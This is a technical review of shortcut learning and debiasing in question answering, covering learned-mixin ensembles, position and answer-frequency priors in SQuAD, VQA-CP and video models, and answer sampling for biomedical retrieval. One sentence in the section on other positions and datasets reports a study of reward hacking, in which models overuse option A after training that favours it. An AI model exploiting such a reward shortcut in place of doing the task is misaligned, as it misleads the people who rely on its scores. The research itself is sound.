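The bias model supplies P(a | s), so the main model is left to learn P(a | r). Clark and colleagues do not divide by P(a), partly because the labels in their inference data are evenly distributed.

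The independence assumption often fails. In one experiment that showed this, a token added to the start of inference hypotheses usually indicated the label, and a second token at the end showed whether the first was reliable. The bias model saw only the first token. The main model learned to cancel out the bias model's contribution when that token was unreliable. In those cases, the main model used alone gave the indicated label a probability of 22.5%, whereas an unbiased model would have given it 33%.

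Their solution, the learned mixin, adds a weight that the main model computes for each example:

p̂ = softmax(log p + g(x) log b), with g(x) ≥ 0.

In the same experiment, g(x) was about 0 when the first token was unreliable and averaged 1.91 otherwise, and the indicated label got 34.5%.

Training can push the weight towards zero, which lets the main model learn the shortcut. This happened on Adversarial SQuAD, a test set with an extra sentence in each passage that resembles the question but doesn't answer it. Clark and colleagues used a bias model that picks sentences by the words they share with the question. The average weight was 0.13, and F1 was no better than with ordinary training (42.25 against 42.54). Adding a penalty to increase the bias model's influence raised the average weight to 5.16 and F1 to 51.84, but F1 on ordinary SQuAD fell from 80.61 to 75.94. They chose the strength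 of the penalty using the test set, so the gain is probably somewhat overstated.

The method also helps when the training answers are skewed by entity type. Clark and colleagues removed all questions about locations from the training data of TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with supporting documents, and then tested on location questions. Their bias model's only input was which words named persons, places and other entities. Exact match rose from 41.23% to 47.77% with the learned mixin and the penalty. When they removed questions about persons instead, it rose from 39.69% to 44.37%.

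### Why the plain product failed and the weighted one worked

For the first-sentence experiment, Ko and colleagues used the answer prior, which is how often the training answers fall in each sentence, as the bias model. They compared it with the similarity term described above and with random position numbers, a method that keeps the words in order but varies the position number BERT receives for each word. All the models in the table were trained only on answers from the first sentence.

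| Remedy for BERT | F1, first-sentence answers | F1, other answers | F1, all |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.81 | 12.12 | 37.48 |
| Equal similarity at all positions | 86.17 | 15.72 | 39.96 |
| Random position numbers | 80.73 | 34.63 | 50.49 |
| Product of experts | 87.06 | 18.73 | 42.24 |
| Learned mixin | 85.15 | 79.79 | 81.64 |

With the learned mixin, BERT came within four points of the 85.06 it reached with a random sample. The learned mixin also raised BiDAF from 27.92 to 62.84 and XLNet from 45.27 to 79.16, though XLNet lost about five points on first-sentence answers. With the plain product, BiDAF scored 28.36 and XLNet scored 56.43.

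The paper's equations may explain the gap. They set log b to 1 for words in the first sentence and 0 for all others, but these values are the frequencies themselves, not their logarithms. Using logarithms would rule out the later sentences, because the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. Adding 1 to a log probability multiplies the probability by e, or about 2.7, so the plain product favours the first sentence only slightly. The learned mixin weights log b by g(x), which averaged 7.42 for BERT during training. A weight of that size gives a factor of e^7.42, or about 1,670.

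Suppose a passage has 125 words, 25 of them in the first sentence, and a main model that gives every word the same probability.

| Combination | Factor for first-sentence words | Probability on the first sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Main model alone | 1 | 20% |
| Product of experts | 2.7 | 40% |
| Learned mixin at the average weight | 1,670 | 99.8% |

With the plain product, 60% of the probability is still on sentences that never contain the answer, so the main model can greatly reduce its training error by learning the shortcut of rejecting them. With the learned mixin, rejecting those sentences reduces the error very little, and the remaining errors are about which words in the first sentence answer the question. This is close to the effect of deleting the later sentences during training, and the two scores are also close (81.64 and 81.18).

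This explanation is an inference from the published equations and assumes the experiments followed them. Ko and colleagues conclude from the average weight only that the two sets of probabilities need to be balanced. If the inference is right, the plain product did poorly because of the scale of the bias term, and a product with a stronger first-sentence term might have worked about as well.

The same arithmetic would explain why a prior over individual word positions barely helped (38.41 with the product, 38.59 with the mixin). A position that holds 3% of the answers gets a term of 0.03, and even with a weight of 7.42, that becomes a factor of only about 1.25.

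Tran and Kretchmar train a reader on first sentences alone, without a bias model. At test time, a second model rewrites each sentence of the passage so that it makes sense by itself, the reader proposes an answer from each, and the system picks the most probable one. The training data also pairs questions with similarly worded sentences that don't contain the answer, so that the reader learns to recognize when a sentence has none. Across their six models, F1 on answers outside the first sentence rose from 22.9 to 73.4, but F1 on first-sentence answers fell from 91.1 to 81.2. For BERT-base, the overall score works out at about 71, ten points below what Ko and colleagues got by deleting later sentences in training and then reading whole passages. The rewriting can also lose information. For example, a question about the cost of the stadium for Super Bowl 50 needs one sentence that names the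 stadium and another that gives the price.

### Other positions and datasets

The remedy barely changes BERT's score when the model is trained on the full SQuAD training set. BERT scored 88.63 without it, 88.87 with the product and 88.44 with the mixin. The answer prior is much flatter in the full set, so the bias term has little influence.

The same effect appears when the training answers all come from a later sentence, though it weakens further into the passage. BERT scored 43.14 after training only on answers from the second sentence, 52.89 for the third, 58.01 for the fourth and 66.69 for the fifth onwards. The learned mixin raised these scores to 80.36, 77.91, 73.72 and 72.30. A fourth sentence starts at a different word in every passage, which makes its position harder to exploit and probably also makes the bias model less precise.

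Ko and colleagues repeated the test on NewsQA and on Natural Questions, which pairs real Google queries with web text. The restricted training sets had 17,000 examples for NewsQA and 40,000 for Natural Questions. The table shows BERT's F1 on each complete development set.

| Training data | NewsQA | NewsQA, learned mixin | Natural Questions | Natural Questions, learned mixin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
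| All examples | 69.94 | 69.42 | 78.79 | 79.04 |
| First-sentence answers only | 27.99 | 44.50 | 56.79 | 72.83 |
| Later answers only | 56.15 | 58.22 | 49.59 | 60.63 |

On NewsQA, the remedy recovered well under half of the loss. Part of the remaining gap may come from the smaller training sets, but there is no random sample of the same size to test this.

All these experiments give the model a single passage. The researchers did not test models that write their answers, but expected them to be less vulnerable than models that output positions. Skewed positions also affect other kinds of system. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) finds that retrievers work best near the evidence position emphasised in training. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) finds that many models overuse option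 A after multiple-choice training that favours it.

### Distance from the question's words

Answers can also have a typical position relative to the question's words. In *Look to the Right*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) measure the distance from the answer to the nearest word that occurs in both the question and the passage. The distance is negative if that word comes before the answer, positive if it comes after, and zero if it is part of the answer. For the question "When did Vera Lind write *The Tar Kettle*?" and the passage "Vera Lind wrote *The Tar Kettle* in 1931", the nearest shared word is "Kettle", two words before the answer, so the relative position is −2.

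In SQuAD, these relative positions cluster around zero. Shinoda and colleagues built four skewed training sets, each limited to certain positions. The largest contained the 33,256 examples with negative positions. The table shows BERT's F1 by relative position in the test data.

| Relative position | All training data | Negative positions only | Negative only, learned mixin |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 or lower | 82.19 | 78.17 | 77.00 |
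| −2 | 90.82 | 88.34 | 86.72 |
| −1 | 90.25 | 88.38 | 86.25 |
| 0 | 86.47 | 67.82 | 74.26 |
| 1 | 92.49 | 71.62 | 82.66 |
| 2 | 90.14 | 77.22 | 82.81 |
| 3 or higher | 81.43 | 69.54 | 75.94 |

Scores fell by 2 to 4 points for positions that occurred in training and by 12 to 21 points for those that didn't. The smaller training set therefore explains only a small part of the loss. The drop is much smaller than in the first-sentence experiment, perhaps because a shared word on the left usually leaves many possible answers, and the model still has to choose among them.

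The remedy in the last column uses a bias model whose only input is which words of the passage also occur in the question. It learns the dataset's pattern, so nobody has to know in advance which relative positions are common. A rule-based alternative, written for each skewed dataset, was usually better on familiar positions and worse on unfamiliar ones. Combining the rule with the plain product was harmful, lowering F1 at position 1 from 71.62 to 25.23 after training on negative positions.

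With the full training set, the learned mixin raised F1 from 67.11 to 80.44 on questions that share no word with the passage. But there are only 15 such questions, and Shinoda and colleagues call the result unreliable.

### Which shortcut a model learns first

Real datasets often allow several shortcuts at once. To compare them, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, trained BERT and RoBERTa on examples from SQuAD and Natural Questions where three shortcuts all give the right answer. The shortcuts are to look in the first sentence, to choose the sentence that shares the longest run of words with the question, and to pick the only name of the right entity type. The researchers then tested the models on questions where only one of the three works.

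Both models scored highest on questions where only the first-sentence shortcut worked, on both datasets and throughout training. Most of the rise in scores came in the first few hundred training steps. The other two shortcuts also helped somewhat, so the models had learned a mixture of all three.

A second measure treats learning as compression. The model trains on a small part of the data and predicts the answers in the next part, then adds that part to its training data and repeats the process. The more bits it takes in total to encode the correct answers, the harder the data is to learn. On Natural Questions, BERT needed 6.28 kilobits when only the first-sentence shortcut worked, 12.24 when only word matching worked and 11.76 when only entity types worked. On SQuAD, the figures were closer (4.65, 4.94 and 5.75), and RoBERTa learned word matching most easily.

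Shinoda and colleagues compared two other shortcuts in multiple-choice data: choosing the option with a telltale word, such as "and" in RACE, and choosing the option that shares the most words with the passage and question. Models relied more on shared words at first and more on the telltale word by the end of training. The researchers suggest that these networks can compare words from the start but need hundreds of steps to learn which word is telltale in a given dataset.

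They also varied the share of counterexamples, meaning training examples where the shortcut fails. With 5,000 SQuAD examples, BERT did equally well on both kinds of test question when 70% of the training answers were outside the first sentence. In SQuAD itself, the share is 68%, which may be why BERT scored almost the same on both kinds (88.68 and 88.61) in Ko and colleagues' full-data experiment. In RACE, the gap closed at 80% counterexamples for the telltale word and 90% for shared words. For word matching and entity types in SQuAD, the gap persisted at almost every share.

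Shinoda and colleagues conclude that easily learned shortcuts take fewer counterexamples to correct, and that changing the data is not enough for shortcuts that are harder to learn. The second conclusion is less certain. A question that closely matches one sentence of the passage is easier for any competent reader, so part of the performance gap between such questions and others might remain even without a shortcut.

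### When nobody knows the shortcut

Researchers can use the answer prior as a bias model only if they suspect that answer position is the shortcut. A new dataset may contain a shortcut nobody has thought of. Several methods therefore train a deliberately poor model and use it as the bias model, on the assumption that it learns mostly shortcuts.

In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) train a copy of the main model on a small random part of the data and use it as the bias model. With a product of experts, this raised BERT's accuracy from 61.5% to 68.5% on HANS, the inference test set built to expose the word-overlap shortcut, but lowered it from 84.5% to 80.7% on ordinary MultiNLI examples. Using a bias model designed for the word-overlap shortcut gave 67.9% on HANS.

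*Learning from others' mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) uses a much smaller network as the bias model, with 4 million adjustable numbers against BERT's 110 million. Training with the product alone raised F1 on Adversarial SQuAD only from 53.98 to 54.92. Adding the ordinary training objective raised it to 56.80, while F1 on regular SQuAD fell from 88.68 to 86.49. The bias model must not be too capable. When it had 41 million adjustable numbers, the main model got 97% right on the HANS examples where the shortcut fails but 3% where it works, so it had roughly learned the opposite of the shortcut.

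*End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training* (Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues, 2021) derives the bias model from the main model's early layers. *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* (2020) uses a lower-capacity model instead.

These methods answer the objection for datasets with a fair number of counterexamples. They would probably work poorly on training data like Ko and colleagues', which has none. Sanh and colleagues added a token to natural language inference examples that revealed the label in a chosen share of cases, and the benefit of their method shrank as that share approached 100%. The main model learns from the bias model's confident mistakes, and there were hardly any when the token almost always revealed the label. A hand-built position prior has an advantage on such data because it doesn't distinguish between words in the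 first sentence, so the main model still has to learn to read that sentence.

A more recent study, *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026), uses the name for a different method. Its equations give each example less weight the more confident a hypothesis-only bias model is, whether or not that model's prediction is correct, and never multiply the two models' probabilities. A small model trained on SNLI this way had an accuracy of 89.10%, against 89.30% with ordinary training, and the share of its predictions that agreed with the bias model fell from 49.85% to 45.00%. The paper labels its test of different weighting strengths as simulated.

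Mathew gives two figures for the bias model's accuracy, 57.7% and 45.80%, but only the second is compatible with the other results. If the bias model were right on 57.7% of the test examples and the main model wrong on 10.9%, the two would have to agree at least 46.8% of the time, which is more than Mathew reports. A perfect model would agree with the bias model exactly as often as the bias model is right, so if that figure is 45.80%, the reduction in agreement is meaningful. But the word-counting classifier of Gururangan and colleagues reached 67.0%, so this bias model missed many of the dataset's clues, and agreement with it is weak evidence of whether the main model still uses the others.

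## Visual and video question answering when the answer frequencies change

Ko and colleagues had to discard two thirds of SQuAD to give it a strong answer prior. Datasets of questions about photographs already have strong priors, because often only a few answers are likely given the first few words of a question. A model can learn these answers and score well without using the photograph.

### How often each answer is correct in VQA

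The *VQA* dataset (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) contains 614,163 questions about 204,721 photographs. Crowdworkers wrote the questions while looking at the photographs, and ten other people answered each question. A model gets full credit for an answer that at least three of the ten gave. "Yes" makes up 58.8% of the answers to yes/no questions, and "2" makes up 26.0% of the numerical answers.

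| Who or what answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 29.7% |
| Most common answer for the question's opening words | 37.5% |
| Neural network, question only | 50.4% |
| Neural network, question and photograph | 57.8% |
| People, question only | 40.8% |
| People, question and photograph | 83.3% |

Without the photograph, the network scored about ten points higher than people. The people had to guess from general knowledge, while the network had learned which answers were common in this dataset. Adding the photograph raised the network's score by only seven points, compared with more than 40 for people.

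The priors are stronger within narrower groups of questions. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) report in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that "tennis" is correct for 41% of questions that start with "What sport is", "2" for 39% of those that start with "How many", and "yes" for 98% of those that start with "Is there a clock". Answering "yes" to every question that starts with "Do you see a" scores 87%. One reason "yes" is so common is that the workers who wrote the questions could see the photograph, and people rarely ask about a clock tower unless there is one.

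To weaken these priors, Goyal and colleagues added photographs. For each question, workers looked through 24 photographs similar to the original and picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. They found none for 22% of the questions, such as those about the colour of a banana. Models trained on the original data lost six or seven points of accuracy on the resulting dataset, VQA v2, with a question-only network falling from 48.2% to 41.4% and the strongest model from 60.4% to 54.2%. Some of the loss may have occurred because similar photographs are harder to tell apart.

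### Different answers in training and test

In VQA v2, the training and test questions still have similar answer frequencies, so relying on any remaining prior helps a model on the test. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, divided the data so that these frequencies differ. They grouped questions that had the same opening words and the same answer, then put each whole group in either the training set or the test set. For example, "What color is the" questions answered "white" form one group, and those answered "black" form another. They picked training groups that covered the words in the test set, and stopped when the test set held about a third of the data.

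VQA-CP, short for "changing priors", has one version for each version of VQA. In VQA-CP v2, the most common answer to "what sport" questions is "tennis" in training and "baseball" in the test. Unfamiliar vocabulary is not the difficulty, because 99% of the content words in test questions also occur in training questions.

The researchers trained and tested six systems on both splits of the data. The neural module network combines parts chosen to fit the structure of the question, and the two attention models learn which regions of the photograph to use.

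| System | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 | VQA-CP v2, yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for the opening words | 32.1% | 8.8% | 19.4% |
| Question-only network | 43.0% | 16.0% | 35.1% |
| The same network with the photograph | 51.6% | 19.7% | 34.3% |
| Neural module network | 51.6% | 27.5% | 38.9% |
| Stacked attention network | 52.0% | 25.0% | 38.4% |
| MCB, attention model that won a 2016 contest | 59.7% | 36.3% | 41.0% |

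Every system lost more than 23 points, and all of them did worse than random guessing on yes/no questions. In VQA-CP v1, accuracy on questions starting with "Is there a" fell by about 70% because the most common answer was "no" in training and "yes" in the test.

This is a severe test. If the training set has all the "no" answers to a type of question and the test set has all the "yes" answers, no training example of that type contradicts the prior. A model can learn to use the photograph for such questions only by generalising from other types. As with the first-sentence experiment on SQuAD, the drop reflects training on a shortcut with no counterexamples, and it probably overstates how much the models ignore photographs on ordinary data.

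Agrawal, Batra and colleagues also built a model, GVQA, that separates finding things in the photograph from deciding what kind of answer the question needs. The part that examines the photograph does not receive the question's opening words, and the model answers yes/no questions by checking whether something is present. GVQA scored 31.3% on VQA-CP v2, compared with 25.0% for the stacked attention network it extends, but it scored lower than that network on VQA v2, 48.2% against 52.0%. Most of the gain on VQA-CP v2 was on yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 38.4% to 58.0%. On questions with answers other than yes, no or a number, accuracy rose only from 21.7% to 22.1%.

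### Scoring well by reversing the prior

Later methods raised scores on VQA-CP v2 above 50%. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) argues that this progress is largely misleading. For a given question type, answers that are common in the training set are rare in the test set, and vice versa, so a method can score well by preferring answers that were rare in training. VQA-CP has no official validation set, and most researchers had tuned their methods on the test set, which favours methods that do this even if nobody intends it. They had then checked ordinary accuracy by retraining on VQA v2, where the answers are more balanced and a method has less skew to reverse.

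Teney and colleagues tried some very simple methods to measure what reversing the answer frequencies can achieve on its own. They held out 8,000 training questions, which keep the old frequencies, for the comparison. One method ignores the photograph and picks an answer at random, giving each answer a probability inversely proportional to its training frequency for that question type. Another takes an ordinary trained model and discards its top answer. A third also trains the model on questions paired with random photographs, and penalises it for giving the correct answer to those.

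| Method | Held-out training questions, all | Test, yes/no | Test, number | Test, other | Test, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 64.7% | 43.0% | 12.2% | 44.0% | 38.8% |
| Random answers, inverted frequencies | 24.4% | 83.3% | 49.3% | 0.02% | 31.8% |
| Ordinary model without its top answer | 30.9% | 82.4% | 27.6% | 22.3% | 40.6% |
| Random photographs, strong penalty | 54.2% | 83.9% | 41.6% | 44.2% | 55.4% |

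Random guessing with inverted answer frequencies did better on yes/no and number questions than any published method in the comparison. Clark and colleagues' bias-model method, the learned mixin with an added penalty, scored 72.6% on yes/no questions and 31.1% on number questions.

The random-photograph method resembles published ones more closely. It had the best overall test score but lost more than ten points on the held-out questions. When retrained on VQA v2, it lost less than three points, so the usual check would have missed most of the drop. A weaker penalty raised accuracy on "other" questions by two points in the test and lowered it by about two points on the held-out ones, which may reflect a small real improvement.

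A high score on VQA-CP is therefore poor evidence that a model uses the photograph, although this doesn't prove that any particular published method works by reversal. There is more direct evidence against methods that train a model to rely on regions of the photograph that people marked as important. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!*, found that randomly chosen regions improved accuracy about as much as the marked ones.

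Niu and Zhang (2021), in *Introspective Distillation for Robust Question Answering*, accept that many methods assume very different or even reversed frequencies, and try to preserve accuracy under both sets of frequencies. They first train a teacher model that can make predictions with or without the prior. A second model then learns from a mixture of the correct label and the teacher's prediction without the prior. The weight on the label is

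w = s_without / (s_with + s_without),

where s is the inverse of the teacher's error on that example. If the teacher does much better with the prior than without it, w is small and the second model learns mainly from the prediction without the prior.

With the learned mixin as the teacher, accuracy on the 8,000 held-out questions rose from 58.4% to 63.7%, while accuracy on the VQA-CP test fell only from 52.0% to 51.3%. A stronger teacher, CSS, which adds edited training examples, gave 58.6% on the held-out questions and 60.2% on the test. But on yes/no questions, the model trained with CSS scored 89.2% on the test and only 64.8% on the held-out set. There is no obvious reason why a model that answers from the photograph would do so much better when the answer frequencies are reversed, so this model probably still reverses the prior to some extent.

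*Beyond Question-Based Biases* (Dancette, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) tested such methods without changing the answer frequencies. It searched VQA v2's training data for simple rules that predict an answer from words in the question and objects in the photograph. One rule predicts "tennis" if the question contains "what" and "sport" and the photograph contains a racket. This rule is correct for 98% of the 667 training examples it covers, but fails when someone asks which sport the field in the background is for. About 90% of the 1.1 million rules combine words with objects, so a prior based on the question alone misses most of them.

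The researchers then collected 63,298 validation questions for which every applicable rule gives a wrong answer. A standard model scored 63.5% on the whole validation set and 33.9% on these counterexamples. Six of seven methods for reducing bias had gained between 4 and 19 points on VQA-CP, but on the counterexamples the seven changed accuracy by between −1.7 and +0.5 points. RUBi, which Dancette and Cadène had helped to develop, did slightly worse than the standard model. VQA v2 has weaker question-based priors than VQA-CP, so the methods had less to correct, but the result suggests that the earlier gains depended on the artificial reversal.

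Other tests also avoid reversing the answer frequencies. In *Roses Are Red, Violets Are Blue... but Should Vqa Expect Them To?*, Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2020) divide questions into groups, such as questions about objects on walls, and score rare and common answers separately within each group. *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* (2022) extends this approach to nine kinds of shortcut, each with its own test set of rare answers.

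### Filtering the training data for video models

In *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning*, Shin, Kim and Kim (2026) found that removing the questions a model can answer without the video did not prevent a shortcut in language models that accept video.

Their training clips come from Something-Something v2, in which people perform simple actions with objects. Each clip has a label based on a template, such as "Opening [X]". The researchers turned each clip into a multiple-choice question whose wrong options are similar templates, such as "Closing [X]", filled in with the same objects. The base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answered every question three times without the video, with the options in a different order each time. The researchers removed the questions it got right all three times, which made up 10.4% of the training set, and filtered the test questions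 the same way.

On new clips from the same source, fine-tuning on the remaining 57,000 or so questions raised accuracy from 49.1% to 89.6% with the video and from 19.3% to 49.8% without it. On Perception Test, which has different videos and freely written options, accuracy with the video stayed at 61.1%, while accuracy without it rose from 21.3% to 38.3%. On the training source, accuracy without the video was already far above chance after one pass through the data, or with only 1,000 training questions, and it rose by at least 20 points in all seven models tested.

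The filter failed because it removes only questions whose answers the base model can already guess from the text. It can't detect patterns that the base model hasn't learned but could learn from many examples. A text-only model trained on the dataset itself, like the hypothesis-only classifiers for SNLI, would detect these patterns better.

The filter also makes the rise in text-only accuracy look larger than it is. Random guessing would score 25.7% on the training source and about 33% on Perception Test, where questions have three options. The base model scores below chance because the filter removed questions it had answered correctly, so a fine-tuned model that guessed at random would seem to have improved. Measured from chance, the text-only gain is about 24 points on the training source and only five on Perception Test. But the fine-tuned model wasn't guessing at random on Perception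 Test. Without the video, its answers had an entropy of 0.37, compared with 0.90 for the base model. Entropy measures uncertainty and has a maximum of 1.10 here.

Shin and colleagues show that the model learned a text shortcut, but they do not identify which regularity it learned, so the shortcut may not be a frequency prior. They do rule out the position of the correct option. The correct letters were almost evenly distributed, and reshuffling the options in every pass through the data barely changed the rise in text-only accuracy (30.2 points instead of 30.5).

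Part of the gain over chance may come from how the questions were built. Eight of the 16 families of similar templates contain only two templates, so the researchers added two filler options that are never correct for those clips. These families supply about 43% of the test questions. A model that learned to rule out the fillers and otherwise guessed would score about 36% without the video, which would explain a little under half of the gain. This is an inference from the published design, but it fits the results of fine-tuning on NExT-QA and STAR, two datasets with freely written options, where text-only accuracy rose by only 8.1 and 11.6 points.

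### Keeping the update away from text-only directions

Shin and colleagues' remedy, VETO, can be used without knowing the regularity. Each layer multiplies an input vector by a matrix of weights W, and fine-tuning adds an update ΔW to that matrix. VETO stops the update from changing how the layer responds to the inputs that text alone produces.

First, the base model processes 400 questions without their videos. For each layer, the n input vectors become the columns of a matrix H, from which one computes

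C = (1/n) H Hᵀ.

The eigenvectors of C with the largest eigenvalues are the directions in which the text-only inputs are strongest. VETO keeps just enough of them to account for 95% of the sum of the eigenvalues, and makes them the columns of a matrix U. After every training step, it replaces the update with

ΔW P, where P = I − U Uᵀ.

For any vector u in the text-only directions, Pu = 0, so (W + ΔW P)u = Wu and the layer's output is the same as before fine-tuning. Suppose inputs have two components and text alone produces only the first. P then changes an update of (3, 4) to (0, 4). The output for (1, 0), a text-only input, stays the same, while the output for (1, 1), where the video has added the second component, changes by 4.

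In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the text-only directions take up about 7% of the input dimensions. The table shows accuracy after fine-tuning with the projection, without it, and with a control that removes the same number of random directions.

| Training | Training source, with video | Training source, text only | Perception Test, with video | Perception Test, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 49.1% | 19.3% | 61.1% | 21.3% |
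| Ordinary fine-tuning | 89.6% | 49.8% | 61.1% | 38.3% |
| Random directions removed | 89.6% | 49.6% | 62.1% | 35.2% |
| Text-only directions removed (VETO) | 89.2% | 25.3% | 64.3% | 26.2% |

VETO kept almost all of the gain on the training source while text-only accuracy stayed at chance, so the model did not need the shortcut for that improvement. The random control shows that the choice of directions matters. On five other video tests, VETO beat ordinary fine-tuning by 1.5 to 3.4 points. Ordinary fine-tuning also beat the base model on four of them, so its lack of gain on Perception Test is not typical.

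In a single training run, the learned mixin with its penalty lowered text-only accuracy on the training source to 32.6%, but accuracy with the video fell to 83.4%. Applying the projection only at the start of training left text-only accuracy at 49.2%, because later steps moved the update back into the text-only directions. Applying it once after training cut text-only accuracy to 21.6% but reduced accuracy with the video to 82.4%, because it removed things the model had learned along those directions.

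VETO also blocks legitimate new uses of the text along the same directions. This did little harm in these experiments, but it might do more in a task where the model has to learn unfamiliar terminology as well as what to look for in the video.

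## Four ways of sampling answers for biomedical question answering

VQA-CP's creators changed its answer frequencies by dividing existing questions differently between training and test. When a program generates the training questions, researchers can set the frequencies directly by choosing the answers first. Dua and colleagues tried four ways of choosing answers for BioASQ, a set of questions that biomedical experts wrote about research articles. The experiment was part of a larger study of how systems trained on Wikipedia perform on other kinds of text.

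### A system trained on Wikipedia and tested elsewhere

The original training questions came from Natural Questions and BoolQ, both of which use Wikipedia. The reader also trained on cloze versions of Natural Questions. To make these, the researchers found the Wikipedia sentence that best matched each question and answer, and replaced the answer with a blank. They left the cloze versions out of the retriever's training data because they had lowered its performance in early trials.

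They then tested the system on seven target datasets. The table shows Acc@100 for two retrievers before any adaptation. BM25 scores each passage by a weighted count of the words it shares with the question, and needs no training. DPR uses neural networks to turn the question and each passage into vectors, then ranks the passages by how similar their vectors are to the question's.

| Dataset | Text to search | BM25 | DPR |
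|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | PubMed abstracts | 62.1% | 50.4% |
| CliCR | PubMed abstracts | 45.1% | 23.9% |
| Quasar-S | Stack Overflow posts | 83.1% | 50.4% |
| Quasar-T | Reddit posts | 70.5% | 54.8% |
| NewsQA | CNN and Daily Mail articles | 51.3% | 12.5% |
| SearchQA | Wikipedia | 70.8% | 63.0% |
| COLIEE | Japanese legal codes in English | 82.6% | 73.4% |

COLIEE's answers are "yes" or "no", so a hit there means finding the passage that settles the question.

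BM25 did better than DPR on all seven datasets. In *RobustQA*, Han, Qi and colleagues (2023) also found this on BioASQ, where BM25 had a hit among its first five passages for 45.0% of questions, compared with 32.0% for DPR.

Dua and colleagues examined 50 errors by Spider, another trained retriever, and found two main causes. The first was that Spider favoured short passages when passage lengths varied. Its Acc@100 on Natural Questions fell from 83.4% to 68.2% when they pooled all the text collections, but recovered when they excluded passages under 50 words. The second was a change in entity types. For example, in a question about a list of Indian nuclear sites, "plants" means power stations, but in PubMed it usually means living things. Dua and colleagues suggest that Spider is especially prone to this because it is trained to match passages that share recurring names.

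The reader, Fusion-in-Decoder, encodes 100 passages separately and then writes one answer using all of them. In the experiments on sampled answers, BM25 retrieved the passages.

### Choosing 50,000 answers

The researchers ran spaCy, an off-the-shelf language program, on the PubMed text to find entities and assign each a broad type. They then chose 50,000 entities as answers to cloze questions. For example, replacing "Metformin" with a blank turns the invented sentence "Metformin is a common treatment for type 2 diabetes" into a question. A search finds related passages, the retriever learns to match the question to them, and the reader learns to fill the blank.

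All passages in this experiment came from Wikipedia. Dua and colleagues chose BioASQ because the original system already did reasonably well on it with Wikipedia passages, so they could keep the text collection fixed while varying the answers. This doesn't completely isolate the effect of the answer prior, because changing the answers also changes the sentences turned into questions and the passages paired with them.

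The four strategies were:

- **Random:** draw entities at random "based on entity type categories".
- **Uniform:** draw equally from every entity type.
- **Most frequent:** take the entities that occur most often.
- **Matched:** draw types in the same proportions as among the answers in BioASQ's training set.

The paper describes random sampling only loosely. It seems to mean sampling each type in proportion to how often it appears in the text, since giving every type the same chance would be uniform sampling.

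Suppose the entities in an invented medical text collection are 60% chemicals, 25% diseases, 10% genes and 5% persons, while the answers in the target dataset are 20% chemicals, 45% diseases, 30% genes and 5% persons. Three of the strategies would then give these numbers of training answers:

| Strategy | Chemicals | Diseases | Genes | Persons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, in proportion to the text | 30,000 | 12,500 | 5,000 | 2,500 |
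| Uniform | 12,500 | 12,500 | 12,500 | 12,500 |
| Matched | 10,000 | 22,500 | 15,000 | 2,500 |

Uniform sampling selects five times as many person answers as random sampling does, although persons are rare in both the text and the target answers. If the text mentions only 4,000 different persons, uniform sampling also has to use some of them more than once to fill the quota.

The numbers for the most frequent entities can't be calculated from the percentages, because this strategy ranks individual names regardless of type. If a few thousand chemicals account for most of the repetition, chemicals could make up far more than 60% of the answers. So this strategy changes the prior over individual entities as well as over types.

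The actual types were probably less medical than these. The standard English spaCy models have categories such as person, organisation, date and quantity, but none for diseases, genes or drugs. If the researchers used one of those models, even the matched sample may have fitted BioASQ's answers only roughly. They do not report how many answers of each type any strategy produced, so readers cannot calculate how far each sample was from the target.

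### Results on BioASQ

The table shows the retriever's Acc@100 and the F1 of two readers. Both readers start from T5, a text-generation model, but one T5 was pretrained on general web pages and the other on PubMed articles.

| Sampling strategy | Retriever, Acc@100 | Reader, web text, F1 | Reader, PubMed text, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 45.35 | 33.50 | 33.51 |
| Uniform | 50.02 | 39.07 | 35.97 |
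| Most frequent | 39.33 | 38.18 | 34.90 |
| Matched | 47.48 | 41.33 | 36.71 |

Uniform sampling worked best for the retriever, and matched sampling for both readers. Sampling the most frequent entities worked worst for the retriever, scoring six points below random sampling. In the reader trained on web text, however, it beat random sampling by almost five points.

The strategies rank in the same order for both readers, which is some evidence that the order isn't an accident of one training run. But the differences are much smaller with the PubMed reader, where the best and worst strategies are 3.2 points apart, compared with 7.8 for the other reader.

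Surprisingly, learning from PubMed did not help with biomedical questions. Dua and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between PubMed and the Wikipedia-based data they then used to fine-tune the reader. Han and colleagues got the opposite result. When they trained BERT further on a small amount of unlabelled biomedical text before fine-tuning it on Natural Questions, F1 on BioASQ rose from 28.36 to 30.56. Their model had already learned from general text before it saw biomedical text, whereas the PubMed reader may have started with too little general text.

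### Why the retriever and the reader may differ

According to Dua and colleagues, the retriever got this result because uniform sampling lets it learn from all types of answers and generalise better to unseen answer distributions. They take the reader's result as evidence that answer priors influence readers. They don't explain why the retriever didn't benefit more from matched sampling.

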